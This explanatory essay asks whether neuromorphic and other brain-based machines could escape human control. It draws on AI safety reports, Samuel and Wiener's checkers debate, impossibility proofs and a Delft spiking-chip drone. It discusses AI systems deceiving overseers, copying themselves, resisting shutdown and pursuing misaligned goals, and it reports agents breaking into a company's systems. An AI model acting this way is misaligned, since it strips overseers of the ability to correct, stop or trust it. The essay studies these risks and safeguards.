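# Could neuromorphic and other brain-based machines become uncontrollable?

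## What these machines are and what losing control of one would mean

A neuromorphic machine is a computer whose hardware computes with artificial neurons and synapses modelled on those of the brain. A neuron is a nerve cell, and a synapse is the junction through which one neuron acts on the next. A neural-engineered machine has a controller made of living nerve tissue, or one that researchers copied or adapted from a nervous system. Some people fear that machines of either kind could escape human control, because brains have purposes of their own and a machine with enough of a brain's features might acquire some too. Whether it would depends largely on which features it has.

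Neuromorphic engineering took shape in the late 1980s, when the American engineer Carver Mead began designing silicon circuits that imitate the early stages of vision. Its main attraction is energy efficiency. Oliver Rhodes, who works on neuromorphic computing in Manchester, told Scallan (2026), in *Rebuilding the brain with neuromorphic computing*, that a brain handles sight, sound, touch and smell together on perhaps three meals a day. Engineers would like some of that efficiency in devices that have to be small and light, which are the typical application in the review by Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues (2025), *Neuromorphic computing at scale*.

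### How a neuromorphic chip works

An ordinary computer keeps its data in one place and does its arithmetic in another, and moving numbers between the two uses energy. A brain stores what it has learned in the strengths of the connections between neurons, which are also where the signals pass. Neuromorphic designers copy this by putting memory next to the circuits that use it. Rhodes also mentions that this arrangement restricts the algorithms a chip can run, and that part of his field's research is finding algorithms that fit.

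Neuromorphic chips also differ in when they compute. A conventional chip running a neural network usually recomputes every unit on every pass, even units whose input has not changed. Most neuromorphic chips run spiking neural networks, whose units send brief pulses, called spikes, when their accumulated input crosses a threshold. A unit has nothing to compute until a spike arrives, so Rhodes and his colleagues put their processors to sleep until then.

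The standard simple unit is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It holds a single number, V, which stands for the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. At each time step the unit keeps a fraction β of its old voltage, loses the rest (the leak) and adds whatever has come in:

V[t+1] = βV[t] + input

When V reaches the threshold, the unit sends a pulse and V drops back to zero. Suppose β is 0.9, the threshold is 1, and an input of 0.3 arrives at every step. Starting from zero, the voltage rises to 0.3, 0.57, 0.813 and then 1.03, so the unit fires at step four and every fourth step after that. With an input of 0.6, it fires at every second step. With an input of 0.05, it never fires, because the leak increasingly offsets the input as the voltage approaches input/(1 − β), which here is 0.5.

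The leak also makes the unit sensitive to timing. Two pulses of 0.6 on consecutive steps raise the voltage to 1.14, and the unit fires. If the same pulses are ten steps apart, most of the first drains away before the second arrives, so the voltage reaches only about 0.81 and the unit doesn't fire.

A single unit is simple enough that anyone can work out its behaviour on paper. A network is harder to predict because each unit's input is a weighted sum of pulses from thousands of others, some of which it influences in turn. Prediction is harder still on chips with plasticity, where the network's own activity changes the weights while the machine is running. Kudithipudi and colleagues count this on-chip learning among the advantages of neuromorphic computing, but it also means that the network running a month later may not be exactly the one engineers tested in the laboratory.

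### Hardware, algorithms and tissue

Discussions of "brain-like computers" often mix up hardware built on the brain's plan, algorithms that borrow from the brain, and nervous tissue itself, whether living or copied. Even researchers in the field combine the first two. Kudithipudi and colleagues, for example, define neuromorphic computing as an approach to both hardware and algorithm design. But either can be used without the other. A laptop can run a spiking neural network by working through the equation above for one unit after another, though this uses more energy than neuromorphic hardware would. IBM's NorthPole chip uses ideas from the brain to speed up neural networks, but neurons are not its core computing units, so the review leaves it off a chart of how many neurons each machine contains. Most current worry about AI centres on systems that contain no neuromorphic hardware. Today's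 leading AI agents are built on large language models, which are networks trained on text, and these run on conventional chips.

A machine's goals, if it has any, come from its algorithm and its training. Moving a trained network from a conventional chip to a neuromorphic one leaves those goals unchanged, provided that it computes the same thing. The chip does change how much electricity the machine needs, and therefore where it can operate. A data centre's operator can shut down a system that depends on it, but a machine that runs for hours on a small battery lacks this external off switch. That is a better reason to think about neuromorphic hardware than any resemblance between its circuits and a mind.

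Researchers can also grow living neurons on electrodes and connect them to a machine, or map the wiring of an animal's brain and run the map as a program. No engineer specified what the network should do in either case. Rhodes points out that much about the brain remains unknown, which makes it difficult to use as a blueprint, so researchers can copy a circuit without being able to explain it. A copied circuit is software that anyone with the file can duplicate, while living cells need warmth and nutrients and cannot be sent over a cable.

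### What "loss of control" means

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives perhaps the most broadly backed definition of loss of control. The report surveys the evidence and had an advisory panel from more than 30 countries and international organisations. In a loss-of-control scenario, one or more general-purpose AI systems (those able to perform a wide variety of tasks) operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had a looser condition on regaining control, "no clear path to regaining control", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses nearly the same wording as that edition.

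Some cases meet one version of the definition but not the other. Suppose a country could get rid of a program only by shutting down every data centre for a month. Recovery would be possible but ruinous, so the case counts as loss of control under the newer wording and arguably not under the older. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible", which is sensible because responders can act only while recovery remains possible. An ordinary malfunction, such as a robot driving into a wall, meets none of these definitions because the owner can just pick the robot up.

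Loss of control can be active or passive. In the active form, the system works against human control, for example by concealing what it does or making itself hard to shut down. In the passive form, people stop exercising control that they formally have. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, this can happen because the machine's decisions become too opaque, complex or fast for anyone to check, or because people trust the machine and nobody requires them to check. Competition also encourages firms to give up control, because a firm that insists on human review may fall behind one that doesn't.

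There is already small-scale evidence of the habits behind passive loss of control. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours unaided was about 6% lower after several months of working with AI. They also cite a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when the correction took extra effort. These studies measured a decline in the skill and attention people need to use an off switch well, though nobody lost control of a system, since a hospital can switch the software off.

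The 2025 edition gives two conditions for the active form of loss of control. A system must be capable of undermining human control and disposed to do so. The relevant capabilities include long-range planning, deceiving overseers, recognising when it is being tested, and copying itself to other computers. The disposition can come from a person who instructs the system to resist interference, but the more common worry is misalignment, a difference between what a system pursues and what its makers or users intended.

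A system can be misaligned without malice or much intelligence. In one experiment that both editions describe, researchers rewarded an AI agent for collecting a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same spot during training, so the agent learned to go to that spot, and it still went there after the researchers moved the coin. This agent had the wrong goal but no means of defending it, so it met neither condition. The theoretical argument for concern is that a sufficiently capable system with a wrong goal would have a reason to defend it, because almost any goal is harder to reach after someone switches the system off. For example, a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee cannot do so when it is off. Mathematical models support this argument, but they start from a capable system that already has a wrong goal. How often training would produce such a system is a separate and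 largely empirical question.

Bengio and colleagues keep both conditions and add a third factor, the deployment environment, which covers how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. This factor matters a lot for brain-based machines because the same spiking chip is harmless in a toy but a serious hazard at the controls of a chemical plant.

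Expert estimates of how likely loss of control is cover nearly the whole range. Some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others give it a modest probability but think it deserves attention because the outcome could be as severe as human extinction. Sceptics argue that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. More data on present systems has not settled the disagreement because it is mostly about future systems' capabilities and dispositions, and about where people will deploy them. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, at levels too low to enable loss of control. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The *Singapore Consensus*, dated August, still describes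 the evidence as showing component capabilities, without demonstrating that current systems could cause a full loss of control.

### Losing control when no machine gains it

The definitions so far depend on whether the machine has escaped control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, first posted in June 2026) instead defines control by what people can do. They are in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Goals that would come about anyway, such as the sun rising, do not count.

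An entity in this sense may be a person, a company or a country. To be in control, it must be able to set its goals and change them when they fail. It also needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with whatever happens in its surroundings. Chin and colleagues take this last requirement from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who called it requisite variety. Finally, the parts of the system must work toward compatible goals. If any of these conditions fails, control weakens, and an AI system can cause the failure without taking charge of anything. Chin and colleagues give the examples of a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and a research journal swamped with fake submissions. The judge and the editor keep their positions but can no longer do their jobs reliably, and no machine has gained the power they lost.

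This broader definition captures something real, but it also covers much else. By the same reasoning, a blizzard takes away a family's control over the temperature of their living room. Chin and colleagues accept this consequence and write that the potential for such losses has existed for a long time. The broader definition also leaves out what makes the narrower one alarming, which is that people may be unable to undo the result. But the narrower definition covers only general-purpose AI, and neither a chip that steers a drone nor a dish of neurons that moves a robot is general-purpose. Taken strictly, it excludes nearly every existing brain-based machine before anyone has examined one.

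Safety engineers have long dealt with machines of this narrower sort. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply a safety-engineering method to AI in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. They treat the machine and its operators as one control structure and examine its controller, actuators, sensors and delays to find where control could fail. They stress that an accident can happen even when every component behaves as intended. For example, a drone may respond correctly to each command and still crash because the commands arrive half a second late.

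### Four questions to put to a machine

The *International AI Safety Report* defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Barrett and colleagues quote it, refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists self-replication among the possible sources of that risk. Both can be applied to any machine, however simple, by asking whether people can predict what it will do, correct it when it does something else, stop it, and keep it from spreading to places where they did not put it.

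A thermostat passes easily on all four questions. It turns the heating on below one temperature and off above another, so its owner can predict what it will do from the setting. Turning the dial corrects it, cutting the power stops it, and it cannot make another thermostat. Chin and colleagues also use a thermostat to show that a machine can be fully under control and still fail at its task. If the heater is too weak for a blizzard, or the thermostat checks the room only once a year, the house goes cold because the owner can't control the temperature, despite having full control of the machine. The four questions don't cover whether a machine is up to its task, but when a machine flies or drives, that kind of failure can kill people just as loss of control can.

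A self-driving car is only partly predictable. Its engineers can predict that it will stop at a red light, but they cannot list everything it will do, because a trained network interprets the camera images and will sooner or later encounter a scene unlike anything in its training examples. They can estimate how many errors the car will make over many miles. That estimate is good enough for an insurer, but it does not predict what the car will do in a particular unfamiliar scene.

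Whether a person can correct the car depends on who they are. A passenger can choose another destination but cannot change how the car recognises a cyclist. Once someone has found a fault, the manufacturer can retrain the network and send out an update, though retraining it to handle one scene may change how it handles others. Chin and colleagues argue that control is always relative to who holds it and at what level. In this case, the manufacturer may be able to correct the car when nobody inside it can.

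A passenger can usually stop the car with a brake pedal or a button. This works only if the passenger uses it in time, and someone who has had no reason to touch it for a year is probably looking at a phone. That is passive loss of control on a small scale. Active loss of control would require a car that had learned in training that braking by the passenger lowered its score, and that could disable the pedal. No ordinary car meets both conditions. Engineers can rule out the second by connecting the pedal directly to the brakes, so that the software cannot disable it, whatever the network has learned.

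The manufacturer, not the car itself, copies the car's software into every vehicle of the model, so a software fault in one is a fault in all of them. Bengio and colleagues likewise observe that a flaw in a single general-purpose model can appear in every application that relies on it. The car manufacturer keeps a list of the vehicles and can recall them. If a program could copy itself onto computers that its makers did not know about, they would have no such list, and switching off the original would not stop the copies.

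## Samuel's checkers program and Wiener's 1960 warning

In the 1950s Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, wrote a program that learned to play checkers better than he could. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), cited IBM's checkers programs as evidence that machines can escape their makers' control. Samuel published a refutation four months later.

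Samuel's checkers program contained no artificial neurons. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), Samuel considered training a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, but the networks people could build then were far smaller than those of animals. Instead, he designed a program to learn one specific thing and ran it on an ordinary IBM 704 computer. The program is therefore a test of how learning affects human control when the hardware is unlike a brain.

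### How the program learned

Checkers has too many lines of play for a computer to follow each one to the end. Samuel's program looked at least three moves ahead in the opening, counting each side's turn as one move. It looked further when a capture was possible, but never more than 20 moves. It scored the positions it reached and then worked backwards using a procedure called minimax, which assumes that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the machine. If one move leads to a score of +10 or −8, depending on the reply, and another leads to +3 or +1, the program plays the second because its worst outcome is better.

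The score was a weighted sum of features of the board:

score = piece advantage + w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₁₆f₁₆

Each feature f compared the two sides on something like mobility or control of the centre, and each weight w set how much that feature counted. Samuel supplied a list of 38 features, from which the program chose 16 to use at a time and set their weights.

To set the weights, the program checked its own earlier judgements. It saved the score it had given the board at its previous move and compared this with the score that looking ahead now produced. If the new score was higher, the old one had probably been too low, so features that had counted in the machine's favour deserved more weight. If the new score was lower, they deserved less. For each feature, the program kept a running correlation C between the sign of the feature's contribution and the sign of this difference:

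new C = old C + (s − old C)/N

Here s is +1 when the signs agree and −1 when they disagree, and N rises in steps from 16 to 256, so early luck has little effect. A new feature begins at zero and reaches only 0.0625 after one agreement. The program gave the largest weight to the feature with the highest correlation and scaled the others down by powers of two. A feature with a correlation of 0.7 had eight times the weight of one with 0.2. The program moved features that repeatedly had the lowest correlation to the back of a reserve list, and it replaced 29 features in an early series of 28 games.

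The program practiced by playing against itself. One player, Alpha, adjusted its weights after every move, while the other, Beta, kept the same weights for a whole game. When Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. Samuel took three losses as a sign that Alpha's adjustments were going wrong, so the program then set Alpha's leading weight to zero.

Samuel set the term for piece advantage himself and did not let learning change it, because it defined the program's task. If he had reversed the term's sign, he noted, the program would have played "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose one's pieces, and practice would have made it better at losing them.

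### How well it played

Samuel reported that a program could learn to play checkers better than its author, a modest standard, after 8 or 10 hours of machine time. He also tested a simpler method, in which the program memorised about 53,000 positions with their scores. He rated that program a rather better than average novice, but definitely not an expert.

In 1962 the program won a game against Robert Nealey, whom IBM described as a former Connecticut champion and one of the country's foremost players. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, Nealey's tournament results never justified this description, and he won the Connecticut title only in 1966. By 1964 the program consistently beat Samuel, according to Burck's *Will the computer outwit man?* (1964) in *Fortune*. But Samuel's 1967 paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, still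 described it as unable to outplay checkers masters. Experienced players thought its main weakness was the lack of any sustained strategy, according to American Scientist's *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*. No program reached world-champion strength until Chinook, which Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues at the University of Alberta began developing in 1989.

### Wiener's argument

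In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) entirely rejected the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. Many people had concluded from this belief that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. But checkers machines already beat their programmers, after 10 to 20 hours of play by his account, with tactics and even weightings that nobody had foreseen. They therefore "escape from the completely effective control" of the person who made them.

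Wiener's larger worry was that machines would act faster than people could understand them. He accepted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but understanding that comes after the machine has finished its task is too late to prevent harm. He compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand because he can't sense his body's position. An operator can likewise have a working off switch and not know that it is time to use it. In one of Wiener's examples, the owner of a bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

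Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire, and not "a colorful imitation of it". His gravest example was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train it on real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. This is the same fault as a reversed sign in a checkers program, but Samuel could have noticed it within a game or two and tried again.

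Wiener also saw a contradiction in wanting a machine to be both clever and obedient. He wrote that slaveholders had wanted the same of their slaves, and that a clever Greek slave must often have dominated a duller Roman master.

The checkers program supports only part of Wiener's argument. Samuel could not predict how it would play after a day's practice. But it took about 30 seconds over each move, which gave anyone watching plenty of time to intervene, and he could restore an earlier set of weights by hand if learning went wrong. He could also switch it off, and it could not copy itself to another computer. It easily passes three of the four questions. Wiener based his case about speed and irreversibility on the factory and the missiles, which were hypothetical.

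### Samuel's refutation

Wiener's warning reached a public already uneasy about automation. American manufacturers used seven general-purpose digital machines in 1951 and 7,500 a decade later, according to *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004). Samuel replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie", has no will and, malfunctions aside, puts out only what has been put into it (reproduced in Today in Science History, *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer wrote. Anyone who disagreed, he argued, must believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

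Samuel seems to have been right that machines have no will, at least for the machines he knew. His program's score included only features of the checkerboard. The score had no term for staying switched on, and the program could not represent the man who could reset its weights, so it had neither a reason nor the means to resist him.

But a machine can surprise its maker without having a will. A programmer who writes the rules fixes their consequences but may not have worked them out. For example, the rules of checkers determine the result of perfect play, but nobody knew that result until 2007, when Schaeffer's group proved it is a draw.

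Samuel's own paper has more modest examples. A player with two kings against one can nearly always win. When the program looked ahead and found that every available move still led to a win eventually, it had no basis for choosing a quick win over a slow one. Samuel had to make it subtract a little from a score for each move of delay. In early experiments, the program also compared scores that it had computed with different sets of weights, and the learning process began to oscillate, like an electrical circuit with a long delay in its feedback. Samuel did not intend any of this behaviour, although it followed from his instructions.

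Burck reports that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of AI, thought a person was no more or less determinate than a computer, since genes program people at birth and experience programs them afterward. If they were right, a machine that works by rules rather than magic could still be dangerous, because dangerous people follow rules of a similar kind.

Samuel allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain. He told Burck that people might eventually build one and that it would act independently of them, but he put the chance at about that of every American having a heart attack on the same night. He said that too little was known about the brain's connections, and that as people gained the understanding needed to build a mechanical brain, they would also gain more control over it. This argument about control fails for circuits that people copy or grow without understanding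 them.

Burck added that an artificial brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and 1 cent a connection, but his own figures give a much lower total. Ten billion cells with 100 connections each would cost about $10.5 billion, and even with 10,000 connections each they would cost only about $1 trillion.

Samuel never changed his mind about Wiener. In *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, written long after Wiener's death, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and his later concern with automation almost paranoid. In a longer draft, Samuel (1981) complained of people who were "flaying the computer for man's failings". The two men were closer on that point than Samuel thought. When U.S. News & World Report asked Wiener in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might someday get the upper hand, he said the danger was real and was essentially one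 of "intellectual laziness". Passive loss of control is also a human failing, and it can happen with a machine that has no desires.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Wiener's example was a machine that outplayed people at one game. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, considered a more general machine. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to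 keep it under control".

The argument assumes that each round of improvement remains feasible. Designs might become harder to improve as they get better, or each round might have to wait for new factories and slow experiments, so progress could be gradual rather than explosive. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive in the twentieth century, but none did. He also expected the first one to incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry, so a dangerous machine modelled on the brain would probably have surprised him less than it would have surprised Samuel.

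Good stated docility as a condition but gave no method for achieving it. Wiener had already doubted that complete intelligence and complete subservience could go together. Good also wanted the machine itself to explain how to control it, so people would be relying on its advice about the subject on which a misaligned machine would have the most reason to mislead them.

### The claim that control is impossible

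Some computer scientists argue that nobody can guarantee control of such a machine, even in principle. *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues, gives a mathematical version of this claim. It builds on Turing's 1936 result about what is now called the halting problem. No procedure can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a procedure existed, someone could write a program that runs it on its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicts.

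Alfonseca and colleagues imagined a procedure, Harm, that inspects a program before anyone runs it and reports whether it would harm people. Harm must always finish, and must be right about every program and every input. Their argument then runs as follows:

1. Take any program T and any input I.
2. Write a new program that runs T on I, in isolation so that this step hurts nobody, and then does something harmful if T stops.
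3. The new program does harm exactly when T stops on I.
4. By inspecting the new program, Harm would therefore reveal whether T stops on I.
5. Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every T and I, so Harm cannot exist.

The proof applies to superintelligence because a machine that can run any program could run this one, so a procedure for containing the machine would have to cover every program. The proof is valid, but it doesn't depend on the machine's intelligence. If the new program prints the letter q instead of doing harm, the same five steps show that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever print a q, but people don't conclude from this that word processors are uncontrollable.

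The proof also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of states, so in principle someone could follow a deterministic program until it stopped or repeated a state. In practice this is infeasible, since 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes a wider case in *On Controllability of AI* (2020). He writes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before investing in solutions, but nobody has shown that highly capable AI can be controlled. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, and he holds that partial safety is not enough when humanity's survival is at stake.

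Yampolskiy illustrates the problem with a self-driving car whose passenger tells it to stop. The car could brake at once, even in the middle of a motorway. It could wait for a safe place, or infer why the passenger wants to stop and then drive to a rest area, or decide where the passenger ought to go without waiting for an order. The more sensibly the car interprets its passenger's wishes, the less the passenger decides. Yampolskiy also describes a paradoxical order, "Disobey!", which a machine can neither obey nor refuse without contradiction. This is a minor worry, since a machine could report an invalid command and wait for another. The trade-off between good judgement and obedience is more serious, and is close to Wiener's point about the Greek slave.

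Yampolskiy's conclusion is still stronger than his argument supports. As he says, solving the worst case would also solve the easier ones, but failing at the worst case would not show that the easier ones can't be solved. He grants that a fixed tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable, and he leaves the cases in between to future work. The lack of a proof that control is possible leaves the question open. He also quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who points out that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone will ever think of, so a single counterexample would refute it.

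### Programs that people can check

The halting argument rules out a checker that is right about every program, but operators don't need one. They can use a checker that returns "safe" if it finds a proof within a time limit, such as an hour, and "unknown" otherwise, and run only the programs marked "safe". This checker always finishes, and it never approves a harmful program as long as its proofs are correct and cover the right property. It will reject many harmless programs, including most of those written without proof in mind, so engineers have to design their programs to be provable.

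Two properties of Samuel's program can be proved for every set of weights it could have learned, barring bugs and hardware faults. It would always finish choosing a move, because its look-ahead stopped at 20 moves whatever the position, and every position allows a limited number of moves. It would also never choose an illegal move, because it picked from a list of legal ones. Samuel could have guaranteed both properties even though he could not have predicted which move the program would make after ten hours of practice.

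These proofs are easy because "legal move", unlike "harm", has an exact definition. Whether an action harms anyone also depends on facts about the world that are not in the program. Wiener's missile machine could obey every rule of its war game and still destroy the country. For a more capable machine, engineers can hope to prove only narrower claims, such as which switches it can reach or how long it can run without a person's approval. Nobody has shown that such limits would contain a machine much cleverer than the people who set them.

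## A drone flown by a spiking neural chip

Unlike a checkers program, a drone can injure someone when it makes a bad move. In *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight*, Paredes-Vallés, Hagenaars and colleagues (2024) at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands report flight tests of a drone whose vision ran on Loihi, a neuromorphic research chip from Intel. The drone has four rotors, weighs 994 grams, measures 35 centimetres from tip to tip and holds a commanded speed without any outside positioning system.

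Earlier neuromorphic robots performed simpler tasks. One driving robot used 128 neurons to tell apart two lights that flashed at different rates. A 35-neuron network running on Loihi had landed a drone, but the network controlled only vertical motion, and ordinary software processed the camera images.

### From the camera to the motors

An ordinary camera records a full picture many times a second, even when nothing in view changes. In an event camera, each pixel sends a signal, called an event, only when the brightness at that point changes. The Delft drone's event camera faces straight down. As the drone moves, edges in the floor's pattern pass across the pixels and set off events. When it hovers, the camera produces few events, and most are noise.

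A small conventional computer on the drone collects events for five milliseconds at a time. It keeps only those from the four corners of the image, at most 90 per corner, and sends them to Loihi as spikes. Loihi runs a separate copy of the same five-layer network for each corner. Each copy has 7,200 neurons and 506,400 synapses, for a total of 28,800 neurons. Its output spikes encode optical flow, the direction and speed at which the floor's pattern moves across that corner of the image.

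Four corners are enough to work out how the drone is moving. If the pattern moves the same way in all four, the drone is flying sideways. If it spreads outwards, the drone is descending, and if it circles, the drone is turning. This works only over a flat, textured floor that stays still.

Optical flow measures speed divided by height, because a floor twice as far away seems to move half as fast. The user's commands, called set points, therefore use the same unit. A sideways set point of 0.5 per second means 1 metre per second at a height of 2 metres, and half that speed at 1 metre. For a landing, the user sets a descent of 0.5 per second, so the drone should always lose height at half its current height per second:

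h(t) = h₀·exp(−0.5t)

A drone starting at 2.5 metres would be at about 1.5 metres after one second, 0.9 after two and 0.3 after four. It slows down as it nears the floor, without measuring its height. In the real landings, the rate of descent settled near the target value, then oscillated when the drone was close to the ground.

The last step is a weighted sum. The preprint of *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight* (Paredes-Vallés, Hagenaars and colleagues, 2023) lists nine inputs (the estimated motion, the drone's tilt and the set point) and four outputs (thrust, two tilt angles and a turning rate), so the controller has 36 weights. An ordinary autopilot then converts the outputs into rotor speeds. The whole loop runs about 200 times a second.

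Loihi used 0.94 watts when idle and only 7 to 12 milliwatts more while running the network. The team measured this on a board with 32 chips, whereas the drone carried two. They also ran the same network on a Jetson Nano, a small conventional computer for robots. In its low-power mode, the Jetson used more than 2 watts and ran the network only 14 times a second, far too slowly to fly this drone. A conventional network suited the Jetson better, but in the same mode it still ran fewer than 60 times a second on recordings of slow flight.

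### Training and flight results

The team trained the vision network on 25 minutes of recordings from the drone's camera and kept another 15 minutes for evaluation. No one gave the network the right answers during training. A moving edge leaves a smear of events, and shifting each event back along the edge's path turns the smear into a sharp line if the motion estimate is correct. Training adjusted the weights to make these lines sharper.

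Spikes make such training difficult because the usual method calculates how much the error would change if a weight changed slightly, and a small change usually leaves a neuron's output unchanged at zero or one. The team used a common workaround called a surrogate gradient, which replaces the sudden jump at the threshold with a smooth slope during training.

The team evolved the controller in a simulator. They started with 100 random sets of weights, made randomly altered copies, kept the 100 sets that followed the set points best, and repeated the last two steps for about 25,000 generations. They then moved the controller to the real drone without retraining it, although they tuned some scaling factors by hand.

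In the simulator, the controller reached all 16 set points. The real drone hovered, landed and flew sideways, even while turning, but it barely reached a sideways set point of 0.5 and never reached 1.0. Paredes-Vallés and colleagues attribute this mainly to air resistance and the simplicity of the controller, which could not add up a persistent error over time and correct more strongly for it. When they connected a hand-tuned conventional controller that could do this, the drone reached the faster set points.

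The team also tested the drone in lighting that was absent from the network's training. Flickering lights produced many false events, but the drone still landed properly. In the darkest setting, there were almost no events, and the motion estimates were too inaccurate for the drone to land successfully.

Spiking also reduced accuracy. The network's average error was 0.083 pixels per five-millisecond window, while a comparable conventional network, too large for the drone's chips, had an error of 0.057.

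The drone could not avoid walls, recognise people or navigate to a destination, because its network represented none of them. MAVLab's *Fully neuromorphic vision and control for autonomous drone flight*, the Delft laboratory's own page about the project, says that practical uses will require smaller neuromorphic hardware and progress on harder tasks such as navigation.

### Control while the weights stay fixed

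The Delft drone's neural network did not learn in flight, so its weights stayed fixed, which makes the network unusually easy to predict. Loihi is a digital chip, and the team's software simulation matched its neurons exactly, so an engineer could record the events from a flight, replay them on a desktop computer and get the same spikes. The drone's movement through the air is harder to predict. In simulation, the drone reached every set point, but the real drone did not because it met more drag.

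A user can correct the drone in flight by changing the set point. Engineers can make larger corrections on the ground. Because the team kept vision and control separate, engineers can replace the controller without changing the vision network. A fault in the vision network would take longer to fix because it would require retraining half a million connections.

Stopping a drone is harder than stopping a checkers program, because a drone that loses power in flight falls. Stopping it safely means landing it, which requires working sensors. In a dark room, the sensor failure that makes someone want to land the drone also prevents it from landing by itself. The Delft team used a separate motion-capture system as a failsafe, with external cameras that tracked the drone. A drone outdoors would need some other backup.

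The battery also limits flight time. It holds roughly 27 watt-hours, enough to run Loihi alone for more than a day, but four small propellers holding up a kilogram would drain it in minutes. The worry that an efficient chip removes the external off switch therefore applies less to drones than to stationary machines.

The network cannot spread by itself, because it can only influence four numbers sent to an autopilot. People can copy it easily, though. If each weight were stored separately at six bits, the weights for one corner would take up about 380 kilobytes, less than many photographs.

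### If the chip kept learning

Engineers would have good reasons to let such a chip keep learning after release. The Delft network trained over a floor with a printed flower pattern. A drone that kept learning might adapt to grass or to a chipped propeller.

The best-known rule for learning on a neuromorphic chip is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. It strengthens a synapse when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one, as it would if it had helped to cause the second spike:

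Δw = A·exp(−Δt/τ)

Here Δw is the change in the weight, Δt is the delay between the two spikes, A is the largest possible change, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the delay grows. The usual form of the rule weakens the synapse when the receiving neuron fires first. With A = 0.01, τ = 20 milliseconds and a delay of 10 milliseconds, each pairing adds about 0.006 to the weight. A hundred pairings add about 0.6 if the weight has no limit and nothing weakens the synapse in the meantime.

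That is a large change for a neuron with a threshold of 1. Suppose the weight starts at 0.5, too low for one incoming spike to make the neuron fire. After 100 pairings, which would take ten seconds at ten pairings a second, the weight is about 1.1 and one spike is enough. The process also reinforces itself, because each time the stronger synapse makes the neuron fire, it produces another pairing.

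This rule strengthens any synapses with the right timing, including those active during a bad landing, because it doesn't depend on how well the drone flies. One remedy is to add a reward function, which scores the machine's behaviour, and scale each weight change by the score. Paredes-Vallés and colleagues cite a simulation in which 32 input neurons and two output neurons learned this way to stay in the middle of a road.

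A reward function guides learning, but it can reinforce the wrong behavior. For example, a delivery drone might lose points for lateness. Every order to land would make it late, so learning would weaken the connections that make it obey. Engineers can prevent this by connecting the landing order directly to the autopilot, as with the self-driving car's brake pedal.

Even with a sensible reward, learning makes earlier tests less informative. Suppose a manufacturer flies a drone for 1,000 hours without an accident, then sells it with learning switched on. Those hours are evidence only about the weights the drone had at the time. If learning was on during the tests, the manufacturer knows something about how the weights tend to change, but only in the places where it flew the drone.

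Learning also means that two identical drones, one flown over lawns and the other over gravel, will end up with different weights. After a crash, investigators would need the weights as they were at that moment, since the released version might handle the same scene well. An update may not fix the fault unless it overwrites the weights, which erases what each drone has learned.

Gradual drift is easy to miss because each flight looks much like the last. An owner who compares only consecutive flights could accept many small changes that together would have failed the original test.

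### Keeping a learning machine close to the one people tested

The simplest safeguard is to cap how far a weight can move. If the synapse in the example can gain no more than 0.1, it reaches its cap on the 17th pairing. Its weight is then 0.6, and one spike still cannot make the neuron fire.

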